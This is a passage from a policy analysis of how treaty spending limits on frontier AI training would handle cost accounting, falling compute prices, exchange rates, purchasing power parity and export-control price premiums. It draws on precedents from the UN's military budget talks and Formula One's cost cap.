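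The state laws partly define who belongs to a group. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an affiliate as a person who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. This would cover a subsidiary that sells cheap chips. It could miss a cloud company that owns a large minority stake in the developer and gives it a discount in return for more shares. A spending limit would have to value the discounted service at the market price, even when the two companies are formally independent.

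Free electricity would save a developer far less than free chips would. Under the same assumptions as for V3, the electricity for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would cost about $49 million, compared with $700 million to rent the chips. Governments can also subsidise developers with land and cheap loans, which may not appear in the developers' accounts. Valuing computing at the market rent would correct for most of these subsidies.

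State-owned companies pose a harder problem. If one ministry controls a bank, a power company and three AI laboratories, all five are affiliates under the Californian definition. If affiliates are counted together, the three laboratories would share one spending limit, while three private rivals would have one each. But if they are counted separately, the state could divide one project among as many laboratories as it liked. A limit on each country's total spending would avoid this, but governments would then have to decide how to share it out. Drafters would also need a wider definition of a developer. The New York State Senate's bill lists companies, individuals and other "nongovernmental" organisations in its definition of a "person", so it would not obviously cover a government laboratory.

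When one data centre both trains models and serves customers, the developer has to divide the cost between the two. If a site costs $1 billion a year and spends 30% of its chip-hours on training, dividing by chip-hours assigns $300 million to training. A developer could argue instead that it trains only at night, when the chips would otherwise be idle, so training costs no more than the extra electricity. A manager might reasonably use that lower figure to decide whether to start a run, but a treaty that accepted it would let the developer train a very large model and report almost no expense.

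A limit that counts only cash spending could leave out much of the cost of staff who are paid partly in company shares. If 100 researchers each receive $300,000 in cash and $1 million in shares, the limit would count $30 million and leave out $100 million. American accounting rules already require companies to record share awards as an expense, generally at their value when granted. That value is simple to establish for a company on the stock market, but a private company's shares have no daily price, so its auditors would have to judge an estimate that the company has a reason to keep low.

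Finally, a developer can move costs between years. With an annual limit of $100 million in cash, it could spend just under that on chips for three years, then use nearly $300 million worth of hardware in one run. Companies that stockpiled chips before the treaty would have the same advantage without waiting. Counting depreciation instead of cash spreads the purchase over the chips' life, but the company estimates that life itself. Writing a chip off over six years instead of three halves the yearly cost. Once the chip is fully written off, it costs nothing on paper, even though it works as well as before. A limit based on market rent would still count it.

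### Why a fixed sum buys more each year

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that hardware of a given performance was becoming about 30% cheaper each year. The estimate is based on chip prices, and rental prices can move differently for a while, especially during a shortage. The table shows how much compute a fixed limit of $100 million would allow if the price per operation fell at that rate, or somewhat more slowly or quickly. Its figures are based on a starting price of $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

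| Annual fall in price | At the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | 2.2×10^26 | 6.6×10^26 |
| 30% | 7×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 | 4.2×10^26 | 2.5×10^27 |
| 40% | 7×10^25 | 2.0×10^26 | 9.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^28 |

If the amount of computing a dollar buys grew 30% a year, a $100 million limit would allow a run as large as the Grok 4 estimate after about five and a half years. If training efficiency also improved threefold a year, the limit would allow the equivalent of that run after about 16 months. A spending limit therefore loosens as training methods improve, as a FLOP limit does, and also as computing gets cheaper.

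A spending limit might even speed up the fall in prices. If the largest developers all had to cut their budgets, they would order fewer chips, and Nvidia and its competitors would probably have to accept lower profit margins. Each permitted dollar would then buy more compute.

Indexing a money limit to consumer prices, the usual method, would make the problem worse. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures each year by California's consumer price index, which tracks household expenses such as food and rent. With 3% inflation, $100 million would have become $116 million after five years. If compute prices fell by 30% a year over the same period, the cost of a run of 10^26 operations would have dropped from $140 million to about $24 million. Since the bill covered only models that exceeded both the compute and dollar thresholds, the smallest run it covered would have grown to about 5×10^26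 operations. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, explains that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027 but not the dollar threshold, so it could not have corrected this.

Tying the limit to an index of compute prices would lower it as compute became cheaper. If prices fell 30% a year, a $100 million limit would drop to about $17 million after five years and still buy 7×10^25 FLOP. The index would have to track the price per operation rather than per chip-hour, because newer chips perform more operations in an hour. Whoever compiled it would also need the prices that large customers pay, which are often confidential and lower than published prices.

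If the limit covers staff as well as compute, an index based only on compute prices would leave less money for wages. For example, a developer might spend $100 million, with $60 million going to compute and $40 million to staff. If compute prices fall by 30% a year and pay rises by 4%, the same compute and staff would cost about $59 million after five years, of which only $10 million would be for compute. A combined index would set the limit at $59 million.

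This would not keep the developer's compute constant. Moving $20 million from staff to compute would have increased its compute by a third at the start, but would triple it after five years. A spending limit is attractive because it lets developers choose among inputs, but that freedom becomes a growing loophole as one input gets cheaper. The parties could close the loophole with a separate limit on compute, but that limit would then replace the spending limit as the main constraint.

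### The case for and against money

A spending limit would slow the discovery of new methods more reliably than their spread. Supporters can argue that every route to a better model costs money, so no developer can avoid the limit by switching from compute to something else. This is mostly true of companies at the frontier, which have to pay for researchers and experiments. It is much less true of those that follow, which can read published methods for free and may be able to learn from a rival's model for little more than the price of using it.

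A second argument for setting limits in money is that companies can comply more cheaply if they choose how to divide their spending between chips and researchers. That seems right, and they can be left that choice if the aim is to reduce total effort on AI. But a company could dismiss half of its researchers and spend the savings on a training run, so it should not have the choice if the aim is to prevent a particularly large and unpredictable run. The treaty drafts are mainly concerned with such runs, so this argument is a weak reason to set their limits in money.

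Spending on a model is hard to check from ordinary company accounts, even audited ones, because they report spending for the whole company. Reasonable measures of that spending can also differ widely, as the V3 example shows. Erben and colleagues point out that outsiders such as cloud companies could verify training compute without seeing a developer's proprietary information. By contrast, an audit of the full programme would need contracts, salaries and supplier prices, and auditors could still miss a payment that someone else made. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider each year whether outsiders can verify who falls within the law. A spending limit would do badly on that criterion, at least for private companies and state laboratories.

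The main argument against setting limits in money is that its value changes. Within one country, indexation can correct for changes in compute prices, but only with a good index and frequent revisions. Between countries, the parties would also have to agree on how to convert currencies and account for different local costs, neither of which is necessary with a limit set in FLOP.

According to Erben and colleagues, one advantage of compute thresholds is that they roughly track how much money a developer needs, and so single out the best-funded companies. If they do, also requiring a model to exceed a cost threshold, as SB 1047 would have done, changes little at first but exempts more and more models as prices fall. A treaty that limits both compute and spending should prohibit developers from exceeding either limit. The spending limit would then restrict research that a limit on single training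 runs doesn't cover, and falling prices could not loosen the compute limit.

Most fixes to a spending limit make it more like a limit on computing operations. Valuing computing at a market rent removes the effect of cheap chips, free power and old purchases. Indexing that rent to the price of an operation removes the effect of falling prices. The limit on computing is then a fixed number of operations expressed in dollars. Money is a useful unit only for staff and data, which have no better one. But a cap on staff spending would restrict how many people may work on AI and what they may earn, which many governments would find harder to defend than a limit on chips.

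## How exchange rates and local prices change a limit's real burden

Suppose states agree on a spending limit of $100 million. A Chinese company spends yuan, so someone has to decide how many yuan the limit allows, and local prices then determine how much training those yuan buy. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how this would work for an AI limit. The results below come from standard economics, and most of the figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

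The real burden of a limit is what it makes a country give up, which may differ from what the figure in the agreement suggests. The term can mean three things:

- The compute allowed is the amount of training that a developer can do within the limit.
- The resources given up are the money, equipment and working time that the limit costs a country, including the cost of compliance.
- The capability forgone is the gap between the models that a country's developers would have built without the limit and those they can build under it.

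A limit's burden on a country can differ widely depending on whether it is measured by the capability the country forgoes or by the share of its resources it gives up. If a rich country had planned a run of 5×10^26 FLOP and a poor one a run of 5×10^25 FLOP, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow both the same compute, but only the rich country would have to reduce its run and forgo capability. The poor country might still give up a larger share of its resources if it had to pay for the same number of auditors from a smaller economy.

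### The compute that a spending limit allows

Developers buy some of their inputs on a world market, where sellers usually quote prices in dollars. Chips and servers are the main examples. Power, buildings and most staff come from the developer's own country and have prices in its currency. The amount of compute that a spending limit allows is:

compute allowed = B / (T + N/e)

B is the limit in dollars. T is the dollar price of the traded inputs that one unit of compute requires, and N is the local-currency price of the local inputs. The exchange rate, e, is in units of local currency per dollar, so N/e is the dollar price of the local inputs.

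Suppose one unit of compute costs $1, with 70 cents for traded inputs and 30 cents for local ones. The dollar then rises by 25% against the local currency, while traded inputs keep the same price in dollars and local inputs keep the same price in local currency. The local inputs now cost 24 cents (30 divided by 1.25), and the whole unit costs 94 cents. If the agreement converts its dollar limit at the current exchange rate, the developer can still spend the equivalent of the same number of dollars, so the limit now allows about 6% more compute (1/0.94).

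Alternatively, the parties could convert the limit into local currency once, at the old exchange rate, and keep that figure. After the dollar rises, the same local sum is worth 80% as many dollars. Compute costs 94% as many dollars as before, so the sum buys 0.80/0.94 of the original compute, which tightens the limit by about 15%.

When the dollar rises by 25%, a limit that follows the dollar allows more compute, because the local 30% of the cost becomes cheaper relative to the limit while chips take up the same share of it as before. A limit that stays in local currency allows less, because the traded 70% becomes a quarter more expensive while local costs are stable. The table shows how the effect depends on the split between traded and local costs.

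| Local share of costs | Limit converted at the current rate | Limit fixed in local currency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% looser | 18% tighter |
| 30% | 6% looser | 15% tighter |
| 50% | 11% looser | 11% tighter |
| 70% | 16% looser | 7% tighter |

A limit on computing costs would be near the top of the table because most of that money goes on hardware, while a limit on the whole research programme would be further down because it includes salaries.

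Setting part of the limit in each currency would remove the effect. In the worked case, the parties could fix 70% of the limit in dollars and 30% in local currency. After the dollar's rise, the two parts would together be worth 94% of the original dollar sum, which is what the original amount of compute would now cost. How well this works depends on how closely the assumed split matches a developer's actual costs, and the split differs between developers.

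The worked case also assumes that local prices do not change. When a currency falls, imports become more expensive and wages tend to rise afterwards, often over several years. If local prices eventually rose by the full 25%, a limit converted at the current rate would again allow the same real spending as it did originally, while one fixed in local currency would allow 20% less.

### What governments could gain from the conversion rule

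A government that wants its developers to train more benefits from a weak currency if the limit is always converted at the current exchange rate. If the limit is converted once and then fixed in local currency, the government benefits from a weak currency on the day of conversion, because the local limit will be higher, and from a strong currency afterwards, because chips will cost less.

Governments influence their exchange rates. China's central bank publishes a central rate for the yuan each day, and the market price may move up to 2% either side of it, according to TASS's *Yuan strengthens against dollar to four-and-a-half-year high*. In November 2026 the bank also tried to slow the yuan's rise by raising the share of foreign-currency deposits that commercial banks must keep with it from 4% to 6%. Global Times' *Yuan's 4-year high driven by FX supply, corporate conversion* quotes an economist's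 estimate that this froze about $24 billion. He thought the measure worked mainly as a signal, because more than $800 billion changes hands in the Chinese market every day.

A government seems very unlikely to change its exchange rate because of an AI limit. In the worked case, a 2% rise in the dollar adds only 0.6% to the compute allowed under current-rate conversion, but it also changes the prices of imports and exports. China's foreign trade came to $6.52 trillion in the first ten months of 2026, TASS reports, while its large technology companies expected to invest about $140 billion in the whole year, according to VnEconomy's *Chìa khoá giúp Trung Quốc tối ưu “từng đồng vốn” AI*.

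Negotiators could gain more from how the conversion rule is worded. A government might propose a conversion date on which its currency was weak, or create a special official rate for AI companies. Moving the conversion date to a day when the dollar was 10% higher would raise a fixed local limit by 10% for as long as the agreement lasted. Using an average of open-market rates over a year or more would greatly limit such gains.

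### Market rates and purchasing power parity

Negotiators might also use purchasing power parity (PPP) instead of the market exchange rate. PPP is the rate at which the same basket of goods and services costs the same in two countries. The World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024) gives two reasons for using PPP: it corrects for differences in price levels, and it avoids fluctuations in market rates.

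For China, a dollar limit is almost twice as high in yuan when converted at the market exchange rate as at purchasing power parity (PPP). The central rate was 6.705 yuan per dollar on 4 December 2026. The World Bank's PPP figure for 2025, reproduced in HistorySaid's *China Highest PPP Conversion Factor*, was 3.40. A limit of $100 million would therefore become 670 million yuan at the market rate and 340 million at PPP. The ratio of the two rates is 0.51, so Chinese prices are on average about half of American ones.

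Local prices affect how much compute a limit allows even if exchange rates never move. Suppose an American company has the same 70/30 split between traded and local inputs, and that traded inputs cost the same in China while local ones cost 51% as much. A unit of compute that costs $1 in the United States then costs about 85 cents in China. If the limit is converted at the market rate, the Chinese company can buy about 17% more compute than the American one. If it is converted at PPP, the Chinese company can buy about 40% less, so the market rate comes closer to allowing both companies the same amount.

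Converting a limit at PPP would be harsher still on many poorer countries. According to the National Statistical Society of China's *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021* (2024), India's economy in 2021 was 3.57 times as large at PPP as at market exchange rates. The ratio was 3.11 for Russia, 2.98 for Indonesia and 2.27 for Brazil. At those ratios, a $100 million limit converted at PPP would let an Indian company spend only $28 million at the market rate and a Brazilian one $44 million, though both would have to pay the full world price for chips.

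General PPP is a poor guide to chip prices because its basket covers the whole economy, including haircuts, rents and school fees. Such services are cheap where wages are low, but buyers in other countries cannot take advantage of those prices. Equipment prices do not follow this pattern. In the World Bank's *ICP 2021* price survey, machinery and equipment was the only category that did not cost more than the world average in North America, where construction cost almost three times the average. In sub-Saharan Africa, it was the only category that was not significantly cheaper than average. The World Bank uses market exchange rates for imports and exports, partly because collecting separate prices for them would be too expensive.

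For wages, PPP is a better guide, since most people are paid in line with local living costs. If a Chinese laboratory moves 50 engineers from research to compliance, it loses 50 engineers' work, and the market rate would understate that loss if their pay is lower than in America. PPP is therefore useful for comparing the resources that countries give up, while market rates are a better guide to the compute a limit allows. Economists make a similar distinction about defence. The World Economic Forum's *How much does China spend on its military?* (2015) reports Jeffrey Frankel's argument that market rates measure economic power better, because that power depends on what a country can buy internationally. By contrast, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Comparison of U.S. and China Gross R&D Investment with PPP Update* uses PPP for research spending, but acknowledges that economists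 debate this.

The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) would probably divide Washington and Beijing. VnEconomy puts the 2026 capital spending of six large American technology companies at about $785 billion, 5.6 times the Chinese figure of $140 billion. If the $140 billion is a market-rate figure, it becomes about $276 billion at PPP, and the American lead shrinks to 2.8 times. American negotiators could use the PPP figure to argue for a tighter Chinese limit, but it would be misleading because much of this money buys equipment. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) criticises similar comparisons of military budgets, arguing that some analysts misuse PPP to inflate categories in which China has a cost advantage.

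Chen, Yu and Guo (2025), economists writing for CF40 Research, argue that the World Bank may overstate China's price level. If they are right, the true PPP rate is below 3.40, and a PPP conversion would give Chinese companies even fewer yuan. The National Statistical Society of China stresses that PPP results are not official statistics and warns that differences in product quality can distort them.

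The yuan's PPP rate has not been especially stable either. It fell by 15% between 2021 and 2025, presumably because Chinese prices rose more slowly than American ones. The market rate in December 2026 was only about 4% above its 2021 average, although it had moved further from that average in between.

### A conversion rate for compute

A better rate would compare the prices of what developers buy. Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, publishes such a rate for defence, a "military PPP" based on his paper *The real military balance* (2022). According to *Buck for the bang*, an article about his work, the rate accounts for how each country divides its budget among wages, operating costs and equipment, and how local prices differ for each. It differs most from market rates for countries that spend little on sophisticated weapons, since missiles and fighter jets offer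 similar value for money everywhere. AI developers spend most of their money on sophisticated equipment, so a compute PPP should stay fairly close to the market rate.

The weights could come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. With staff equity excluded, the staff portion fell to about 19–33% and hardware rose to 61–76%. For the final training run alone, across a larger group of models, chips averaged 44% of the cost, other server parts 29%, connections between servers 17% and energy 9%.

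To turn these into a conversion rate, multiply each weight by the yuan price of an input that costs one dollar in the United States, and add up the results:

compute PPP = hardware share × 6.705 + share of staff and energy × 3.40

This method converts hardware costs at the market exchange rate and all other costs at general PPP. The table applies it to three possible versions of a $100 million limit, using weights close to the estimates by Cottier and colleagues.

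| What the limit covers | Hardware | Staff and energy | Yuan per dollar | Limit in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 91% | 9%, all energy | 6.41 | 641 million |
| Whole programme, without company shares | 70% | 30% | 5.71 | 571 million |
| Whole programme, with company shares | 55% | 45% | 5.22 | 522 million |

If the limit covers only computing, the result is within 5% of the market rate, and a special index hardly seems necessary. An index would matter more for a limit on the whole programme, but the figures for that are less reliable. Cottier and colleagues studied models released up to 2023 and advise against extrapolating the staff share to future models. They also think the 49% staff share for Gemini Ultra is unusually high, partly because Google makes its own chips cheaply and partly because they had to infer the team's size from a list of 941 contributors.

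Their estimates leave out data and data centre buildings. Including the buildings would probably lower China's rate further. According to a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, cited by VnEconomy, cheap land, cheap energy and state support help Chinese companies get more computing capacity from the same investment.

Pay is also difficult to convert, because general PPP implies that Chinese staff cost about half as much as American staff, but the difference can be far from this average in particular occupations. *Buck for the bang* gives starting army pay as $108 a month in China and $1,733 in the United States, a ratio of 16 to one. The difference may be very small for leading AI researchers, because they can take jobs abroad and employers have to compete with foreign salaries. If their pay were the same everywhere, it would belong with the traded inputs, and the compute PPP would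 be close to the market rate even for the whole programme.

Even electricity prices are hard to compare, because computing systems use different amounts of power per operation. VnEconomy cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system uses about 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and provides nearly twice the computing capacity. Each operation therefore takes a little over twice as much electricity. If a Chinese developer using the Huawei system paid half the American price per kilowatt-hour, it would save nothing on electricity per operation. The index would have to compare the cost of computation rather than the cost of power.

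### Whose purchases to price

Even with perfect price data, the conversion rate depends on whose purchases statisticians use to calculate it, a difficulty called the index-number problem. At the prices assumed above, an American mix of $70 of hardware and $30 of staff and energy would cost 571 yuan in China, or 5.71 yuan per dollar.

Suppose that a Chinese company also spends 70% of its budget on hardware and 30% on staff and energy. Staff and energy cost about half as much in China, so the company gets about twice as much of them for each chip as an American company does. If it spends 540 million yuan in total, 378 million goes to hardware, which is $56 million at the market rate. The remaining 162 million yuan pays for staff and energy that would cost $48 million in the United States. An American company would have to spend $104 million to buy the same things, which implies a rate of 5.19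 yuan to the dollar.

The Chinese company's spending is about $95 million under the first calculation, which is within a $100 million limit, but it exceeds the limit under the second. Both calculations are correct. The American basket makes Chinese spending look smaller because it gives less weight to things that are cheap in China, which Chinese companies therefore buy more of.

Statisticians call an index based on the reference country's basket a Laspeyres index and one based on the other country's basket a Paasche index. The usual compromise is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, which the World Bank's *ICP 2021* methodology uses. Here it gives 5.45 yuan per dollar and puts the company's spending at $99 million, just inside the limit. A treaty could adopt the same method, but the parties would need to know how Chinese developers divide their spending, and all four development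 budgets in the study by Cottier and colleagues are for models by American companies.

When a survey covers more than two countries, the World Bank also compares each pair indirectly, through every other country, so that all the rates are consistent with one another. As a result, adding or removing a country can change the rate between two others. If India joined an AI agreement that used this method, the yuan limit could change even though no price in China or the United States had changed.

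Late revisions to conversion rates could also turn a legal project into a violation. The World Bank published full results for 2021 along with revised ones for 2017, and extrapolated the general rates for 2022 and 2023. A treaty body should probably fix the rate before a project begins and apply any revision only to later projects. It would also have to collect its own prices, because the World Bank's 45 categories of expenditure are too broad to show the price of an AI server.

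### One chip with two prices

Export controls have made chips more expensive in China, whereas the calculations so far have assumed that a chip costs the same everywhere. In mid-2025, smugglers charged about 50% more than the American price for a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The price gap for the newer eight-chip B300 server has since become much larger.

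Several news reports together give a rough history of Nvidia server prices in China. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* carries a Reuters report for late 2025 and April 2026. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* cites the Financial Times for the middle of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* summarises a Washington Post investigation that gives the November prices. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) repeats South China Morning Post figures for December.

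| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 1.1–1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | $400,000 | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6 |
| December 2026 | 22 million yuan | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 |

The ratios are uncertain, partly because the reports give different American prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* adds that some Chinese sellers may be middlemen or scammers, so an advertised price may not be one anyone has paid. The upward trend in Chinese prices is much clearer.

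A price premium affects the compute allowed far more than any likely change in the exchange rate. If m is the ratio of the Chinese hardware price to the world price, the formula becomes:

compute allowed = B / (m × T + N/e)

With the original 70/30 split and a ratio of three, a unit of compute costs $2.40 instead of $1, so the same limit allows 42% as much compute. With a ratio of five, it allows 26%. By comparison, the 25% rise in the dollar changed the amount of compute allowed by 6% or 15%.

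This would give the United States considerable influence over China's limit. By enforcing its export rules more strictly, it could reduce the compute that a Chinese company may buy without changing the agreement. The same policy can make chips cheaper elsewhere. After Washington restricted Chinese access to foreign data centres in November 2026, an unusual number of used B300 systems appeared on the market outside China, according to a Goldman Sachs note that Freedom Bunker quotes. The American rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November.

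The parties could equalise the compute that a spending limit allows by valuing hardware at one reference price in every country, such as the American price. A Chinese company that paid $3 million for a server would then record only the American price, but it would still have spent several times as much as an American company on the same machine. The US government might also object to a rule that let companies report smuggled servers for less than they paid.

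Actual purchases would be difficult to audit. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear American sanctions. They can rent it from others, and rents do not follow purchase prices closely. In April, rents in China reached 190,000 yuan a month, apparently for a whole B300 server. That is about 33 yuan per chip-hour, or just under $5, which is less than the American rent seven months later. The dates are too far apart for a proper comparison, but the figures suggest that the premium on purchases had not fully spread to rents. Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden* reports that renting in China was often cheaper than in the United States but now often costs as much or more.

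A limit based on Chinese rents would therefore look less strict than one based on purchase prices. But a quoted rent means little if no machine is available. One reseller told the South China Morning Post that his suppliers had long been out of B300 servers to buy or rent.

If Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, the exchange rate will affect a limit's real burden differently. Freedom Bunker says that China's largest technology companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Chips priced in yuan would count as local inputs in the formula. If every input were local, the exchange rate would not change the real burden of a limit fixed in yuan, but a dollar limit converted at the current rate would loosen by 25% when the dollar rose by 25%. Converting at the current rate suits a country that imports its chips, but it could become the worst choice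 once the country makes its own.

### What a FLOP limit still leaves exposed

Exchange rates cannot change the number of operations that a FLOP limit allows, but they would still affect some of the surrounding costs.

If the agreement set a fine of $10 million, for example, a 25% rise in the dollar would make it 25% more expensive for a company that earns its income in another currency. A fine set as a percentage of worldwide turnover, which the EU's AI Act also uses, adjusts automatically for most companies. A small country that paid inspection fees in dollars would likewise give up more of its own resources whenever its currency fell, although the amount of training its developers could do would stay the same.

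In the worked case, a 25% rise in the dollar also raises the local-currency cost of reaching the limit by 17.5%. This hardly matters at 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI estimates would cost about $1 million. It matters more at 10^27 FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 billion, or 9.4 billion yuan, at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. A company with exactly that budget in yuan could afford only 85% of the run after the dollar rose. Its budget would then stop it before the treaty did, while a richer competitor could still train up to the limit.

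Equal FLOP limits can have unequal effects on capability. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much computing capacity as China. If the largest planned runs differed by the same factor, at 5×10^26 and 5×10^25 FLOP, a limit of 10^26 would force only the American developer to cut back. A limit of 10^24 would force both to cut back, shrinking the American run 500-fold and the Chinese one 50-fold. This would eliminate the American advantage in the size of individual runs, though a developer could still keep a lead through better data and methods.

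An equal limit would bind the biggest spender first if it were set in money, just as it would bind the biggest user of compute first if it were set in compute. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this unequal effect could make an agreement impossible, however well inspectors verify it. He is discussing Plan A, which would give Chinese companies time to catch up. He thinks Washington would probably refuse that, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

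Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would satisfy the United States and got no clear answer. She suspects that many want the largest lead possible. If so, no common limit would be both low enough to slow frontier development and high enough to protect the American position. Friedman suggests starting with narrower and reversible measures, including conditional relief from export controls. Such relief would make it cheaper for Chinese developers to reach a FLOP limit, but would not raise the limit. Under a spending limit that counts actual hardware costs, it would increase the amount of compute they were allowed to use.

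## How earlier spending limits dealt with currencies and prices

In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10%. The countries never made the cuts, but the proposal led UN experts to work out how to compare spending between rival states. Formula One motor racing caps spending by teams that use different currencies, and World Trade Organization (WTO) members set thresholds for public contracts in a basket of currencies. Rule-makers in both cases have had to deal with conversion problems that an AI spending limit would also raise, though neither rule limits what governments may spend.

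### A percentage cut in military budgets

*United Nations Efforts to Reduce Military Expenditures*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2019), traces the proposal's history. In 1958 the Soviet Union asked for military spending cuts of 10–15% by itself, the United States, Britain and France, but the General Assembly voted the idea down. The 1973 version included China and would have put part of the savings into aid for developing countries. The Assembly recommended it by 83 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions. The other four permanent members of the Security Council then refused to join the committee that was supposed to distribute the money, and the committee never formally met.

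Rivals with different currencies can apply a percentage cut without an exchange rate. The planned 2026 capital spending of large American technology companies is 5.6 times the Chinese figure at the market exchange rate and 2.8 times at purchasing power parity. If both sides cut by 10%, both ratios would stay the same, so the negotiators would not have to agree on which one was right.

A percentage cut needs a baseline, and each party has a reason to overstate its own. If China reported $156 billion of AI investment instead of $140 billion, it could promise a 10% cut and reduce nothing. Western governments had the opposite worry about military budgets, that the published Soviet budget left a lot out. If a budget could omit military spending, a state could meet its target by moving weapons research to another ministry's budget. The United States abstained in 1973 partly because there was no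 standard way to measure military spending and no way to verify the cuts.

### What the UN experts built

Mexico proposed a parallel study of how to measure and compare military budgets. Experts reported in 1974 that states would have to agree on what a military budget contains before they could negotiate reductions. Another group designed a standard reporting form in 1976. A panel tested the form with a small number of states, none from the Eastern bloc, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1980 for voluntary use.

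Even if every state used the same headings, each would still report in its own currency and in that year's prices. The experts thought exchange rates were inadequate for comparing these figures because the rates have little to do with domestic prices, some governments set them arbitrarily, and market rates fluctuate when investors move capital. In 1982 the Assembly asked a new group to construct price indexes and purchasing power parities specifically for military spending.

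A military price index tracks the cost of military goods and services in one country from year to year. *Reduction of Military Budgets* (UNODA, 1986) contains the report of an expert group that met six times between 1983 and 1985. The group covered only the states that had agreed to take part. It calculated military purchasing power parities (PPPs) for 1982 and extrapolated them to 1980 and 1981. It kept its method simpler than those some governments used internally, so that states could more easily agree on it in a future treaty.

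The group also found that military prices moved differently from civilian ones, which affects how much a state may spend even when the limit is a percentage cut. Suppose a state with a budget of 100 billion promises to cut 10% in real terms, and over the next year military prices rise by 8% and consumer prices by 4%. The state may spend 97.2 billion if the treaty adjusts for military prices, but only 93.6 billion if it adjusts for consumer prices. The difference is more than a third of the promised cut. Compute prices have fallen relative to consumer prices, and by much more than military prices rise relative to them in this example.

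The results had limits even for the participants. Fontanel (1985), in *Les Comparaisons internationales et intertemporelles des dépenses militaires*, a report for the UN, argued that PPPs help show how much economic effort a country puts into defence but do not measure its military strength, which also depends on its arms industry, its strategy and the quality of its weapons. An AI index would have the same weakness, since two developers with equal real budgets can train very different models.

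In December 1985, the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 13, with 15 abstentions, to have the report published and to invite governments' views on it (UN General Assembly, 1986). The UN never began calculating military purchasing power parities regularly.

### Why no cuts followed

Work on comparing military spending suggests that states can solve most of the measurement problem if they are willing to supply the data. In *Military Expenditure Comparisons*, Cars and Fontanel (1987) reviewed the UN project and concluded that useful comparisons were feasible if there was political will and adequate information. In *International comparisons of military expenditures*, Ward is more cautious and stresses how hard it is to establish what official defence spending covers.

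The Soviet Union and most of its allies supplied no data. In 1982 they voted against continuing the studies, which they saw as a distraction from actual cuts. According to Cars and Fontanel, countries with planned economies argued that disarmament presupposes mutual trust, so nobody needs to verify the figures. Romania, however, led much of the negotiation on reducing budgets, and its figures appear in the returns that the United Nations published in 1987, alongside those of Britain, the United States, Thailand and others.

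The refusal also left unanswered the hardest technical question, which was how reliable a military PPP would be for the Soviet Union. Soviet planners set prices administratively, so the rouble price of a tank did not necessarily reflect what the country gave up to build it. A Soviet military PPP might therefore have been much less reliable than one for Sweden.

Western governments insisted that states had to report reliable figures before they could agree on reductions. The condition was reasonable, but it also suited governments that did not want to cut spending. In 1979 the United States supported further talks but said that no limitation was practicable under present circumstances. Throughout the 1980s, diplomats in the UN Disarmament Commission drafted principles for a future agreement but could not settle whether the text should mention the reporting form. In 1989 the General Assembly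 endorsed a version that did not mention the form, over Western objections.

At the same session the Soviet Union co-wrote a resolution with Britain that accepted the form. The experts had finished their technical work four years earlier, and relations between the two blocs had changed since then, which suggests that the main obstacle was political. Secrecy was partly a political obstacle and partly a technical one, since governments chose to withhold figures that the experts needed. The Toda Peace Institute's *Time is ripe to reduce global military spending* describes secrecy and missing data as a major reason the UN effort got no further.

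The form still exists as the UN Report on Military Expenditures. UNODA reports that many more states took part in the 2000s but that regular participation declined again in the early 2010s.

This is the closest precedent for a spending limit between the United States and China, because it involved armed rivals that did not trust each other's figures. Spending should be easier to measure for AI, because chips have market prices, even if export controls distort them, and many Chinese developers are companies with ordinary accounts. It is much less clear that the politics would be easier. One side could again demand a limit first while the other demands data first. Starting with voluntary reports would postpone that argument, but the UN tried this in 1980 and only about two dozen states were reporting for the rest of the decade.

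### Formula One's cost cap

Formula One's governing body, the FIA, limits what each team may spend in a year on developing, building and racing its cars. Its *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) set the cap at $215 million for a season of up to 24 races and add $1.8 million for each extra race. Teams may divide the money as they like.

Each team reports in the currency of its audited accounts. The FIA converts the cap into that currency once, at what the rules call the Initial Applicable Rate. The rates are $1.2640 per pound, $1.0822 per euro and $1.1316 per Swiss franc, which make the cap £170.09 million, €198.66 million or 189.99 million francs. For any other currency, the rate is the average of daily rates within 60 days of 29 February 2024. A team therefore knows its limit long before the season starts, and later exchange-rate changes do not affect it.

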